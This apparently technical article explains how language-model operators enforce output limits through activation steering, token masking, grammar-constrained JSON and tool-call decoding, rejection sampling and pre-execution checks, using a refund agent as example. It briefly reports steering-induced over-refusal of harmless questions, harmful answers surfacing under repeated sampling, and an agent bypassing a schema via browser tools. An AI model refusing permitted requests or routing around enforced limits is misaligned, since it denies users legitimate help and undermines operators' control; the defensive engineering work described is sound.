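# Activation steering and constrained decoding as ways to keep language models within behavioral limits

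## Where a limit can be enforced while a model writes

A large language model reads a prompt and writes its answer one token at a time. A token is a short word, a fragment of a longer word, or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and adds it to the text, until the answer is complete. Companies that offer a model to customers set rules for its answers. One company needs every answer in valid JSON, a text format that other software can read. Another prohibits legal advice, and nearly all of them prohibit help with weapons.

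Several techniques enforce behavioral limits while a model runs, without retraining it. Activation steering changes the model's internal activations, usually by adding a vector to them, to make a behavior more or less likely. The other techniques act on the output. Constrained decoding forbids certain tokens, guided decoding reweights candidate tokens using a learned score that predicts how the text will turn out, and rejection sampling discards a finished answer that fails a check and generates another.

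Operators use these tools because training and prompting both have limits. Retraining is slow, and customers who rent a model often cannot do it. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Hook v1*, add that taking a live model down for retraining would disrupt every service built on it. Writing the rule into the prompt is easy, but it works only as well as the model follows instructions. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 questions with one-word answers and told it not to use the obvious word. The forbidden word still appeared in 5% of samples when its initial probability was below 0.2, and in 44% when that probability was 0.8 or more. This is a severe test on a small model, since the prompt demands one word and forbids the natural one, but it shows that an instruction reduces the chance of a violation without eliminating it.

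### One token's path through the model

Take the prompt "The capital of France is". The model first turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers, 28 of them in Qwen2.5-7B, and the list that the model computes for a given token at a given layer is called an activation. Each layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. Neither part overwrites what came before. Each adds its result to a running sum, the residual stream, which *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes as

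state after layer ℓ = state after layer ℓ−1 + attention output + feed-forward output.

After the last layer, the model rescales the sum and multiplies it by a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary. This produces one score per token, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. The software then draws a token at random according to those probabilities or, in "greedy" decoding, takes the most likely one. It adds that token to the text and runs the whole computation again.

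Rana applied the final readout to the residual stream after every layer to see where an answer forms. The expected word's probability stayed near zero through the first 22 layers and rose only in the last six. On questions where the model strongly favored one word, that word's final probability was about 0.93 without a prompt rule forbidding it. With the rule, it fell to 0.22 when the model complied and only to 0.86 when it did not. So a rule in the prompt succeeds or fails inside the residual stream, which is also where steering acts.

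### Three places to intervene, and who can reach them

The earliest of these places is the activations. The basic operation, as Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, give it, is

h′ = h + α·v,

where h is the activation at a chosen layer, v is the steering vector and α sets the strength. Builders usually obtain v by comparing activations from examples with and without the behavior. The operation needs access to the model's internals, and possession of the weights does not settle the matter, because software built for fast serving may hide them. Ko and colleagues report that vLLM, a major open-source serving engine, does not let operators read or change internal states. Their plug-in adds that ability at what they call a small decoding overhead. Customers of a closed model are worse off. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference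 page for one of the interfaces through which developers use the company's models, lists no setting for activations.

The next place to enforce a limit is in the logits. An operator who runs the model can alter all of them, for instance with a token mask, a list of tokens whose probability becomes zero at this step. A customer can use only the controls that the provider exposes. OpenAI's interface accepts a JSON schema that the answer must match, a grammar for the input to certain tools, and a "logit bias", a number between −100 and 100 that the software adds to the logits of chosen tokens. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the settings for temperature and token probabilities whenever the model's reasoning mode is on, and developers cannot turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra. Astra still accepts schemas, so its customers can have the provider impose a format, but they cannot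 see the probabilities that many guided-decoding methods would need.

Checking finished text requires only the text, so anyone can check an answer with a parser, a word list or a second model, then withhold it or ask for another. But the user must either wait for the check or risk having read part of an answer that then fails it.

### An example with three tokens

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, with logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so A has a probability of 7.39/11.11, or 0.67. An operator wants to prevent the model from writing A.

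| Token | Logit | Probability | After masking A | After lowering A's logit by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.09 |
| B | 1 | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| C | 0 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

Masking sets A's logit to minus infinity, so its exponential is exactly zero and B and C share all the probability. Lowering the logit by 3, as a steering vector might, leaves it at −1, and A still comes up about once in eleven draws.

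A stronger push would make A less likely, but no finite push can bring its probability to zero, because the exponential of a finite number is always positive. Lee and colleagues note that strong scaling can also make the text less coherent. Greedy decoding hides the problem in the example, where it would pick B every time, but it would still pick A on a prompt where A leads by more than 3.

OpenAI's logit bias doesn't fit neatly into either column. A bias of −100 leaves A with a probability below 10⁻⁴³, so it will never appear in practice, but in *Using logit bias to define token probability* OpenAI promises only that this blocks the token "in most cases".

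### Hard limits, soft limits and small rates

A hard limit makes a forbidden output impossible, while a soft limit only makes it less likely. Compliance with a hard limit does not depend on any learned part of the system being right. For example, *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) describes a method that uses a small statistical model to estimate how likely each partial text is to become an allowed complete text. Even if those estimates are wrong, every complete text the method returns provably satisfies the constraint, as long as some permitted token remains at every step.

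Only some methods that work on a model's output guarantee that it stays within a limit. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) compared methods for making GPT-2, a small older model, obey constraints such as including given keywords. Methods with a built-in guarantee complied 100% of the time, while earlier methods, which had no guarantee, complied between 47.0% and 98.8% of the time.

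A rule that holds in 98.8% of answers, or even 99.9%, will probably still be broken in heavy use. If 0.1% of answers break a rule, and each answer is independent of the others, the chance of at least one violation is 63% in 1,000 answers (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) and over 99% in 5,000. Testing does not easily rule out such rates, because a system that fails an average of three times in 1,000 answers still has a 5% chance of getting through a 1,000-answer test without a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model can look safe in a small trial but give out dangerous information once it handles billions of requests.

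In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models, without jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once with greedy decoding, and to 74.0% at least once when it was sampled randomly 10,000 times per request. For Olmo-3-7B, the best of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. They also found that innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer to a request by several orders of magnitude, so the assumption of independent answers at one steady rate is a simplification. Violations cluster around particular requests, and a determined user can keep asking.

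How much a small rate of violations matters depends on the rule. A program that receives broken JSON can retry a second later, but nobody can take back working weapons instructions once a user has them.

### Who decides that an answer breaks the rule

A hard limit needs an exact account of what it forbids. Some rules have an exact checker, a program that decides without error whether a text complies. Others need a learned judge, a trained model that estimates whether a text breaks the rule and is sometimes wrong. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) calls these two groups of instructions "hard" and "soft" constraints. The names can be confusing because they describe how a violation is recognized rather than how firmly it is prevented. For example, a program can detect Rana's forbidden words perfectly, but the prompt still enforced the ban only softly.

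A requirement that output be valid JSON is easy to enforce because a parser can check it. Grammar-constrained decoding can strictly enforce it during generation by masking, at every step, the tokens that could not lead to a valid string. This limits only the form of the output, so a valid answer may still be false.

A rule against naming a rival is easy to enforce if it only bans a string of letters, though the operator may have to ban several tokens. In OpenAI's example, the word "time" has one token number at the start of a text and a different one after a space, so both must be banned. If the rival is Apple, however, a mask on the name also interferes with recipes for apple pie, while still allowing "the iPhone company". A rule that covers allusions to the company but permits mentions of the fruit needs a judge to interpret the text.

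A limit on legal advice needs a judge from the start. If a tenant asks how long a landlord may keep a deposit, even lawyers could disagree on whether the reply is information or advice. The judge can be a separate model that reads the text, or a check on the activations of the model writing the reply. Lee and colleagues compare those activations with a stored direction that represents a subject such as legal advice.

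A limit on help with weapons also needs a judge, and judging is harder here because some users try to defeat the judge and much of the relevant text is ordinary chemistry. The measured violation rate also depends on the threshold chosen. Angell and colleagues used a judge that scores answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted scores of 0.75 and above as harmful.

An operator can discard every answer the judge flags. This puts a hard limit on flagged answers but only a soft limit on weapons help, because the judge will miss some answers that provide it.

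### Four measures

An evaluation of a limit should measure the violation rate, which is the share of answers that break the rule with the limit in place, as well as wrongful interventions, added computation and side effects. The violation rate is not enough on its own because a model that refuses everything never breaks a rule about what it may say.

*Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways to enforce a limit by having models play Taboo, a game in which a player describes a target word without using the forbidden words on a card. The experiment used 194 Italian cards and enforced the ban in the prompt, in the logits with a token mask, or in the activations with steering. With no ban, Google's small Gemma-3-4b broke the rules on 66.0% of cards. The violation rate was 8.8% with the ban in the prompt, 1.5% with the mask and 44.3% with steering. Almost all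 of the mask's few failures were descriptions that used the target word itself, which the mask did not cover. The steering result may understate what the method can do, because the steered model was not told the forbidden words and the vectors came from a single short prompt for each word.

A wrongful intervention occurs when the limit acts on something the rule allows. The best-known form is over-refusal, the refusal of a permitted request. When Lee and colleagues steered a small Qwen model toward refusal on every prompt, it declined to name two countries that use the euro. Masks can also block permitted words. The Taboo mask blocked an average of 469 tokens per card, including words that only shared their opening letters with a forbidden one. On one card, the forbidden phrase contained the Italian words for "for" and "the", and the mask blocked 2,171 tokens, including common prepositions.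 Another version checked each word once it was complete and backtracked if it was forbidden. This avoided the mistaken bans, with a violation rate of 3.6%.

Enforcing a limit can add delay, computation, expense and preparation. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* that a naive grammar check calls the parser once for every token in the vocabulary at every step, and current vocabularies run from 128,000 to 262,000 tokens. When a customer resamples, OpenAI bills for the tokens in every candidate answer requested, including those the customer throws away.

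Side effects are all the other changes in behavior or capability. They should be measured against the same model with the same sampling settings and no intervention, as in *RealControlBench* (2026). Otherwise, a change in temperature could be mistaken for an effect of steering. Side effects are not always harmful. In the Taboo study, human players guessed the target word from 38.1% of the descriptions written under token-level constraints, 31.0% of the steered ones and 23.4% of those that relied on the prompt, though with eight annotators and 80 cards the ranking is tentative. But when OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b ran without reasoning under token-level constraints, a markedly higher share of its descriptions contained the target word.

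## Forcing valid JSON and permitted tool calls with a grammar

JSON stores data in named fields. The text `{"amount": 40}` is an object with one field, "amount", whose value is 40. A program that reads a model's answer usually needs particular fields with particular kinds of value, which developers describe in a JSON schema. An AI agent calls a tool by writing the tool's name, such as the name of a function that issues refunds, and a JSON object of inputs. The company's software then runs the function. A schema for those inputs defines what the agent may request. Grammar-constrained decoding can strictly enforce the schema, though how much of it is covered depends on the software that does the masking.

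### One object, token by token

Suppose a shop's agent must state where a refund should go. The schema allows only an object with one required field, "to", whose value is "card" or "credit" (store credit). Before the model starts writing, a program called a grammar engine translates the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that generates every permitted text and no others. As the model writes, a parser tracks how far the text has got through those rules. The parser's state determines which tokens could still lead to a permitted text, and the engine masks the rest. The table shows these steps for one answer, assuming for simplicity that the grammar allows no spaces.

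| Text so far | Some tokens the mask allows | Some tokens it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `{` and `{"` | `Sure`, `Sorry`, `[` |
| `{` | `"` and `"to` | `}`, because "to" is required |
| `{"` | `t` and `to` | `amount`, `total` |
| `{"to` | `"` and `":` | `tal` |
| `{"to":` | `"` | `null`, `7` |
| `{"to":"` | `c`, `card`, `credit` | `cash`, `cards` |
| `{"to":"card` | `"` and `"}` | `s`, `,` |
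| `{"to":"card"}` | the token that ends the answer | everything else |

The grammar allows more than one option only when the model fills in the value. If the model gives "cash" a probability of 0.6, "card" 0.3 and "credit" 0.1, the mask removes "cash", and rescaling raises "card" to 0.75 and "credit" to 0.25. The shop gets a valid destination even though the model put most of its probability on an invalid one. The next section covers how overriding the model in this way affects the content of its answers.

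In *Attention Meets Reachability*, Alpay and Senturk (2026) prove that every answer that reaches the end token satisfies the grammar. This holds because each step keeps the text completable and the mask blocks the end token until the text is complete. The grammar is a hard limit because the proof doesn't depend on the logits, but the proof covers only answers that finish.

### Why the parser needs a stack

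For the refund object, the parser could be a finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of states and no other memory. That isn't enough for JSON in general, because objects and lists can be nested to any depth, and a fixed number of states can't keep track of an unlimited number of open brackets. After `{"items":[{"id":7`, for example, the text must still include a `}`, then a `]`, then another `}`. The parser therefore keeps a stack, a list from which it always removes the most recent entry first. It adds an entry for each opening bracket and removes one for each closing bracket.

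Tokens complicate this because their boundaries don't match the grammar's. The single token `"}` ends a string and closes an object. The token `}]}` closes three levels at once, so the engine has to look three entries down the stack to determine whether it is valid. It would be valid after the "items" text above, but `}}` would not.

An engine that checks only the start of a token can miss an illegal ending. Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025), in *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, find this fault in an earlier method for generating code. Their remedy, "token healing", lets a token cross the boundary between two pieces of grammar and requires the next piece to begin with the leftover characters. Engines can also reject legal text. Some vocabularies split one unusual character across several tokens, and Yongmin Li and colleagues, whose work on faster parsing came up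 earlier, traced some of the texts they wrongly rejected to a component built on the assumption that this never happens.

### What a mask costs

Engines check many tokens in advance to avoid calling the parser for every token in the vocabulary. *XGrammar* (2024) does this for tokens whose validity depends only on the parser's current position. It checks the rest, such as `}]}`, against the parser's stack during generation. The paper reports speeds up to 100 times those of earlier engines. Another widely used engine, llguidance, stores the vocabulary as a tree of shared prefixes, so rejecting one token also rules out every longer token that starts with it.

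Yongmin Li and colleagues go further with Parser Stack Classification. They prove that, for any token, a finite-state machine can recognize all the stacks that permit it, and they merge the machines for the whole vocabulary into one. At each step the engine runs this machine over the stack once, and the final state determines which precomputed mask to use. In their tests, this took about 2.5 microseconds per mask, whatever the size of the vocabulary, while llguidance took about 72 on JSON schemas and over 800 on Java and SQL. The method does more of its work in advance, and this preparation averaged between 28 and 53 seconds per schema. For the SQL grammar, it took more than an hour and about 255 gigabytes of memory with two of the three vocabularies. The faster masking would quickly make up for the preparation time if a company used one schema all day, but not if its schemas changed with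 every request.

These times are short compared with the time the model itself needs. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) measured 15 to 17 thousandths of a second per token for an unconstrained model with 8 billion parameters, so 72 millionths would add about half a percent. The time spent on masks matters more on a busy server. A server writing 128 answers together needs 128 masks at every step, which would take a single processor thread about 9 thousandths of a second at 72 millionths each.

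Agents add a difficulty because each request may come with different tools and hence a different grammar. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulated this by drawing 100 tools at random for each request. No request could reuse an entire earlier grammar, but 79.9% of the components had appeared before. The engine therefore stores masks by component and prepares most of them only when they are needed. It also lets the model write freely until it produces the opening tag of a tool call, then applies the grammar for that tool's inputs. Preparation took about 10 milliseconds, compared with more than a second for the original XGrammar, and complete responses took at most 6% longer than without constraints.

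The published speeds conflict, however. Yongmin Li and colleagues timed XGrammar at more than 26,000 microseconds per mask on JSON schemas. The XGrammar-2 paper reports about 126 microseconds for its own engine on a similar collection of schemas, and describes the original XGrammar as fast once the grammar is compiled. The two teams used different schemas and software versions, and each found its own engine the fastest. An operator would do better to time the engines on its own schemas than to rely on either ranking.

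Constraints can even save time. In the refund example, the grammar fixes every character except the value, so the engine could write those characters without running the model. Guidance, the open-source project behind llguidance, does this. Geng and colleagues found that it took 6 to 10 milliseconds per token, much less than the unconstrained model took. Two other engines in the same test, Llamacpp and Outlines, were slower than the unconstrained model, and Outlines also took 3 to 8 seconds to prepare a typical schema.

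### Which schemas the engines enforce

An engine can enforce only the parts of a schema it supports. Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 schemas from public code, programming interfaces and similar sources, and tested six engines on most of them. They counted how many schemas each engine accepted without an error, and how many of those it then produced valid output for. The table shows the results for an easy group of function-call schemas and a hard group of large schemas from the code-sharing site GitHub.

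| Engine | Function calls: accepted | Function calls: valid output | Hard GitHub: accepted | Hard GitHub: valid output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | – | 90% | – | 13% |
| Guidance | 98% | 96% | 60% | 41% |
| Llamacpp | 98% | 95% | 61% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 69% | 28% |
| Outlines | 99% | 95% | 47% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 89% | 9% | 9% |

OpenAI's row comes from its own, stronger model, while the others share a model with only 1 billion parameters, so the rows are not strictly comparable. The gap between the accepted and valid columns matters more than the ranking. XGrammar accepted 69% of the hard schemas but returned valid output for only 28%, even though the technique has a proof behind it. Some failures were timeouts, especially for Outlines, and others occurred because an engine accepted a schema and then ignored a clause it could not handle. On the official JSON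 Schema test suite, which has 45 groups of features, XGrammar let through at least one invalid text in 38 groups and Guidance in one. Guidance rejected a schema outright in 25 groups, compared with three for XGrammar.

For a safety rule, rejecting a schema is much better than ignoring one of its clauses. A developer who gets an error message knows that the limit is missing, but if the clause is ignored, the model can break the rule while everyone believes it is in force. OpenAI took the cautious approach, accepting few of the hard schemas and meeting every one it accepted.

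The figures date from early 2025 and come from the repository of the Guidance project, which has an interest in results that favor Guidance. More recent versions of the engines do better at masking. Yongmin Li and colleagues found that XGrammar gave the right verdict on 100% of their JSON samples and llguidance on 99.9%. They kept only schemas that their conversion script could translate correctly, so their test is weak evidence of how much of the schema language each engine covers.

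### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

Customers of closed models use the provider's engine. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* reports that a version of GPT-4o matched the schema in 100% of the company's tests on complex schemas, compared with under 40% for an older GPT-4 model without the feature. Part of that gain came from training the newer model to understand complicated schemas. Anthropic followed with a trial version in November 2025 and a general release in February 2026, according to its *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025). Both companies guarantee that answers match the schema, with listed exceptions.

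An answer can still be invalid if it is cut off. Generation stops when the answer reaches the customer's maximum length, and a program can't use a fragment such as `{"to":"card`. The mask guarantees only that the fragment could have been completed into a valid answer. A model can also reach the maximum without making progress. JSON allows blank space between its elements, and OpenAI's *Structured outputs* warns that in an older mode, which enforces JSON but no schema, a model may produce blank space endlessly unless the prompt asks for JSON. Li, Rahili and Zhao found the same weakness in their code generator, whose only failures were runs that never finished. Software that receives an answer must therefore check why the model stopped before using the text.

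Refusals are another exception. When a model declines a request for safety reasons, both providers let the refusal override the schema. OpenAI puts the refusal in a separate field. Anthropic marks the response as a refusal but returns the ordinary status code for success, and its *Structured outputs* warns that the text may not match the schema. This exception protects users, but a company that runs its own engine has to build its own. In the first row of the token table, the mask blocks "Sorry" along with "Sure", so the model cannot decline or point out that the customer asked about something else. It has to name a destination for a refund. OpenAI similarly warns that a model may invent values when the input is unrelated to the schema. The remedy is to add an alternative to the schema, such as an object that holds a reason for declining.

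OpenAI and Anthropic support different schema features, and some of the differences matter for safety. OpenAI supports minimum and maximum values for numbers, while Anthropic does not. A request to Anthropic that includes these limits returns an error, but most of its software development kits first move them into the field's description, where they serve only as instructions to the model. Some of the kits then check the finished answer against the original schema, which catches a number outside the limits. Without that check, the model can exceed a limit that the schema appears to enforce. Anthropic also does not guarantee that capitalization will match the list of permitted values. A model might return "Conversation Topic 3" when the list contains only "Conversation topic 3", without an error.

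Both companies also limit schema size. Anthropic allows at most 20 tools per request whose inputs are guaranteed to match their schemas, and it stops compiling a grammar after 180 seconds. OpenAI allows up to 5,000 fields and ten levels of nesting.

### An agent that issues refunds

Now give the shop's agent a tool that pays out money. The company wants it to call only the listed tools, to refund at most €100 at a time, and to pay only to the original card or as store credit. A schema for the tool's inputs could look like this:

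```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_id": {"type": "string"},
    "amount": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 100},
    "to": {"type": "string", "enum": ["card", "credit"]}
  },
  "required": ["order_id", "amount", "to"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The "enum" line lists the permitted recipients. The same masks enforce the cap. Once the model has written `10`, it may add a `0` or end the number, but after `12` it may only end it. Anthropic's models don't support "maximum", so the developer can list the permitted amounts instead. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* does this to limit the number of passengers on a flight booking to whole numbers from 1 to 10. A list of 100 whole-euro amounts is manageable, but refunds to the cent would need 10,000 entries. Strict tool use also guarantees that the tool name is one of those provided.

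Other rules of the shop depend on facts that no fixed schema contains.

| Rule | Can a schema express it? | What else can enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Call only the listed tools | Yes | Software that runs no other tool |
| Refund at most €100 per call | Yes, or with a list of amounts | A comparison before payment |
| Pay only to the card or as store credit | Yes | A comparison before payment |
| Refund only this customer's orders | Only if rebuilt for each customer | A look at the order database |
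| Refund no more than the customer paid | Only if rebuilt for each order | A look at the order database |
| Refund at most €300 per customer per month | No, unless rebuilt after every refund | A running total |
| Refund only goods that arrived damaged | No | A learned judge or a person |

Rebuilding the schema is sometimes worthwhile. If the software has identified the customer, it can list that customer's order numbers in the schema so that the model cannot write any others. Each new list requires compiling a new grammar, a problem XGrammar-2 addresses. It also puts customer data in the schema, and Anthropic stores schemas for up to 24 hours and forbids health information in them. For the recipient, a simpler solution is to leave the field out of the tool and always pay the card on record, so that the agent cannot use that field to misdirect money.

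A more ambitious approach has the parser record facts as the text is generated. Programming languages need this because a program may use only variables it has already defined. The masks described so far rely on context-free grammars, which cannot express that rule. Li, Rahili and Zhao built a parser that records each variable and its type and updates the permitted continuations to match. They used it to generate video game scripts in a simplified version of Lua. They also restricted the language and its available functions, for instance by limiting how often a loop can repeat. With those restrictions, they prove that every finished script runs to its end without an error. Generation slowed from 18.9 to 7.6 tokens per second, though two older ways of preparing the masks reached only about 2.0 and 1.5.

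The guarantee required a purpose-built language and a set of functions designed around it, and it does not ensure that the scripts behave as described. In principle, a similar parser could allow a refund only for an order that an earlier call had looked up, but a shop can get the same protection with a few lines of ordinary code outside the model.

### Checking the call before it runs

The code can go there because a model never runs a tool itself. As OpenAI's *Function calling* describes, the model returns a tool call, and the customer's application executes it and sends back the result. Before executing the call, the application can consult a database, add up earlier refunds, or stop. Such a check is a hard limit on the action, whatever the model wrote, provided that every payment has to pass through it. It could also enforce the €100 cap and the list of recipients without the schema. The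 shop's money is safer if it doesn't depend on the masks, but they are still useful because they spare the agent failed calls and retries.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) built a general tool for such checks, *AgentSpec*. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For the shop, the trigger would be a call to the refund tool, the condition a monthly total above €300, and the response to block the call or ask an employee. In their experiments, AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by agents that run code and all hazardous actions by simulated household robots, and it added a delay of only a few milliseconds. Software applies written rules reliably, so the main risk is that nobody has written the right rule. The rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote for the robots identified only about 71% of the risky actions.

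An agent can sometimes bypass the schema altogether. Anthropic's guarantee does not cover its tools for operating a computer or a web browser, so an agent that can open the shop's payment page could enter any amount there. The payment system then has to enforce the limit. Free-text fields are another gap. If the refund tool had a "note" field, the grammar would ensure the note was a properly quoted string, but the string could contain anything, including an insult or instructions for making a weapon.

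A tool call that meets every formal requirement can still be wrong. Linzhang Li and colleagues tested XGrammar-2 on a standard set of tool-calling tasks with four Llama models. With the grammar, the inputs matched the schema in 100% of the calls the models made, compared with 22% to 67% without it. The share of correct calls also rose, from 46% to 86% for the largest model and from 6% to 33% for the smallest. The models therefore still got between 14% and 67% of cases wrong, even though the format was valid. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) scores the accuracy of values separately from schema compliance for the same reason.

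In the shop, such an error might be an €80 refund for a lamp that arrived intact, issued because the customer told a convincing story or the agent misread the order. The call fits the schema and keeps refunds within the monthly limit. The company can require a person to approve refunds above some amount, and OpenAI's *Programmatic tool calling* describes a setting that pauses certain calls until someone approves them. The shop will still lose some money to mistakes and persuasion on smaller refunds, but the caps limit how much.

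## How token masking changes the content of an answer

A token mask guarantees the form of an answer, but it also changes which valid answer the model gives. If the model writes one valid answer twice as often as another without a mask, that ratio should ideally stay the same with one. Masking does not preserve the ratio because it removes tokens one step at a time, regardless of how likely the remaining tokens are to lead to a valid answer.

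### Three strings that should be equally likely

*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that writes three binary digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each of the eight possible strings has a probability of 1/8. The rule requires exactly one 1, which leaves 001, 010 and 100. These were equally likely before, so each should now have a probability of 1/3.

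Masking gives a different result. At the first digit, both 0 and 1 can lead to a valid string, so the mask blocks neither and the model picks each half the time. After a 1, the mask forces two 0s, so 100 has probability 1/2. After a 0, the second digit can be either 0 or 1 and the mask determines the third, so 001 and 010 each have probability 1/4.

The error can be much larger. In an example from "Grammar-Aligned Decoding" (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the valid strings are 00000 and the 16 five-digit binary strings that start with 1. The correct probability of 00000 is 1/17, but masking again gives it 1/2.

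The same thing happens in real code. In *AdapTrack*, Yongmin Li, Jia Li and colleagues (2025) describe a model completing a PyTorch 2.0 program that needs the rank of a matrix. The model gave 57% of its probability to `matrix_rank`, an old name that this version no longer accepts, 19% to the current name, `linalg.matrix_rank`, and 0.2% to `matrix_power`, which exists but performs a different calculation. With masking, `matrix_power` became the most likely result, at 58%. Several valid names start with "matrix", so the mask allowed that beginning and blocked "rank" only afterward, when the model could no longer switch to "linalg".

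### Feasible mass

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, measure how strongly a mask intervenes by its feasible mass m, the total probability that the model assigns to the allowed tokens at a step before masking. Rescaling after the mask divides each allowed token's probability p by m, so its new probability is q = p/m.

A standard measure of how far one distribution is from another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here is the average of log(q/p) over the tokens that the masked model picks. Since q/p equals 1/m for all of them, the average is simply

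distortion at one step = log(1/m).

In the refund example, the model gave a probability of 0.6 to "cash", which the schema forbids, and a combined 0.4 to the two permitted values. The feasible mass is therefore 0.4, and the distortion is log 2.5, or 0.92 with natural logarithms. A mask that blocks nothing has a feasible mass of 1 and a distortion of 0. The distortion of a whole answer is the sum of the distortions at each step.

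Feasible mass also explains the result for the three strings. Masking divides a string's original probability by the product of the feasible masses at each step. For 001 and 010, the mask forces only the last digit, so the product is 1/2 and the probability rises from 1/8 to 1/4. For 100, it forces the last two digits, so the product is 1/4 and the probability rises from 1/8 to 1/2. Masking therefore raises a string's probability by the largest factor when the model gave the least probability to the allowed tokens.

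However, this measure compares the masked model with the unconstrained model rather than with the correct distribution over valid answers, so it includes some distortion that is unavoidable. In the three-digit example, masking has a distortion of 1.04, but even the correct distribution has a distortion of log(8/3), or 0.98, so only 0.06 is masking's own error. Similarly, if every valid answer must start with a brace to which the model gives a probability of 1%, the distortion is log 100, or 4.6, even though the mask has not favored any valid answer over another.

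Such a step can still lower answer quality, because the model has to continue from an opening it would rarely write. Masking can therefore do harm in two ways. It can distort the model's relative probabilities for valid answers, or the required format can make those answers worse even without that distortion. Fixing one problem may not fix the other.

### The correct rule for choosing a token

To reproduce the model's preferences exactly, the software would have to weight each allowed token by its chance of leading to a valid answer. Alpay and Senturk give the rule as

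correct probability of token v ∝ p(v) × h(v),

where h(v) is the probability that the model, continuing freely after v, ends up with a valid answer. In the three-digit example, a first digit of 0 leaves two digits that must contain exactly one 1, which has a probability of 1/2. A first digit of 1 leaves two digits that must both be 0, which has a probability of 1/4. The weights are 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 and 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, which rescale to 2/3 and 1/3. The model now starts with 1 a third of the time, as it should.

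Alpay and Senturk prove that masking gives exactly the right probabilities at a step when h is the same for every allowed token. Otherwise, the error at that step is at most the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest h. In the refund example, the mask's probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 are right if the model is equally likely to close the object correctly after "card" and after "credit". Masking goes wrong when a permitted value, such as `matrix_power`, begins like a forbidden one that the model prefers, such as `matrix_rank`.

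Computing h is difficult. A parser can determine whether any valid continuation exists, but h also depends on the probability the model gives each one, and finding those probabilities requires running the model. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10⁵¹ ten-token continuations.

### Rejection sampling

In rejection sampling, the model writes whole answers without constraints until one passes an exact checker. The checker accepts every valid answer, so valid answers appear in the same relative proportions as in the model's unconstrained output, without any need to compute h. In the three-digit example, three of the eight strings pass, so it takes 8/3 tries on average, or about 2.7.

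The average number of tries is one divided by the share of the model's answers that are valid. That number grows quickly as valid answers become rare, as happens with longer strings under the same rule.

| Digits | Valid strings | All strings | Average tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,024 | 102 |
| 20 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 52,429 |

Masking would produce a valid 20-digit string on the first try, but half of its strings, rather than one in twenty, would start with 1.

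For JSON, the number of tries that rejection sampling needs depends on the schema. Geng and colleagues measured unconstrained pass rates of 90% for function calls and 13% for hard GitHub schemas. If every schema in a group had the same pass rate, rejection sampling would take an average of 1.1 tries for function calls and 7.7 for hard GitHub schemas. The true averages would be higher because some schemas would almost never pass.

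Running the tries in parallel saves time but not computation. The operator also has to set a maximum number of tries, since even 100 tries at a pass rate of 1% will all fail 37% of the time. If they all fail, the software can return an error or fall back on masking. Either choice keeps the limit hard if the checker is exact, but not if the checker is a learned judge that makes mistakes, as a later section explains.

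### The dispute over reasoning

Rejection sampling preserves the model's relative probabilities for valid answers, but it can't help if the format itself makes the model reason badly. Researchers disagree about how often that happens. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that models reasoned worse when they had to answer in formats such as JSON, and that stricter formats generally did more harm. The company .txt, which develops the Outlines engine, argued in a rebuttal that the study's prompts for structured answers were worse than its prompts for free ones, and that structured answers did at least as well once the prompts were comparable. Geng and colleagues also found small gains in accuracy from constrained decoding. Both .txt and Geng's group build constraint engines, so they have an interest in the outcome.

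Reddy and colleagues separated the effect of the prompt from that of the mask. They tested six models on the 500 math problems in the MATH500 benchmark under three conditions: a plain prompt, a prompt that described a JSON schema, and the schema prompt plus a mask. The table shows the share of correct answers for four of the models.

| Model | Plain prompt | Prompt describes JSON | Same prompt, with mask |
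|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 24.6% | 20.6% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 71.4% | 71.2% | 43.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 39.2% | 38.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 76.0% | 70.8% | 47.6% |

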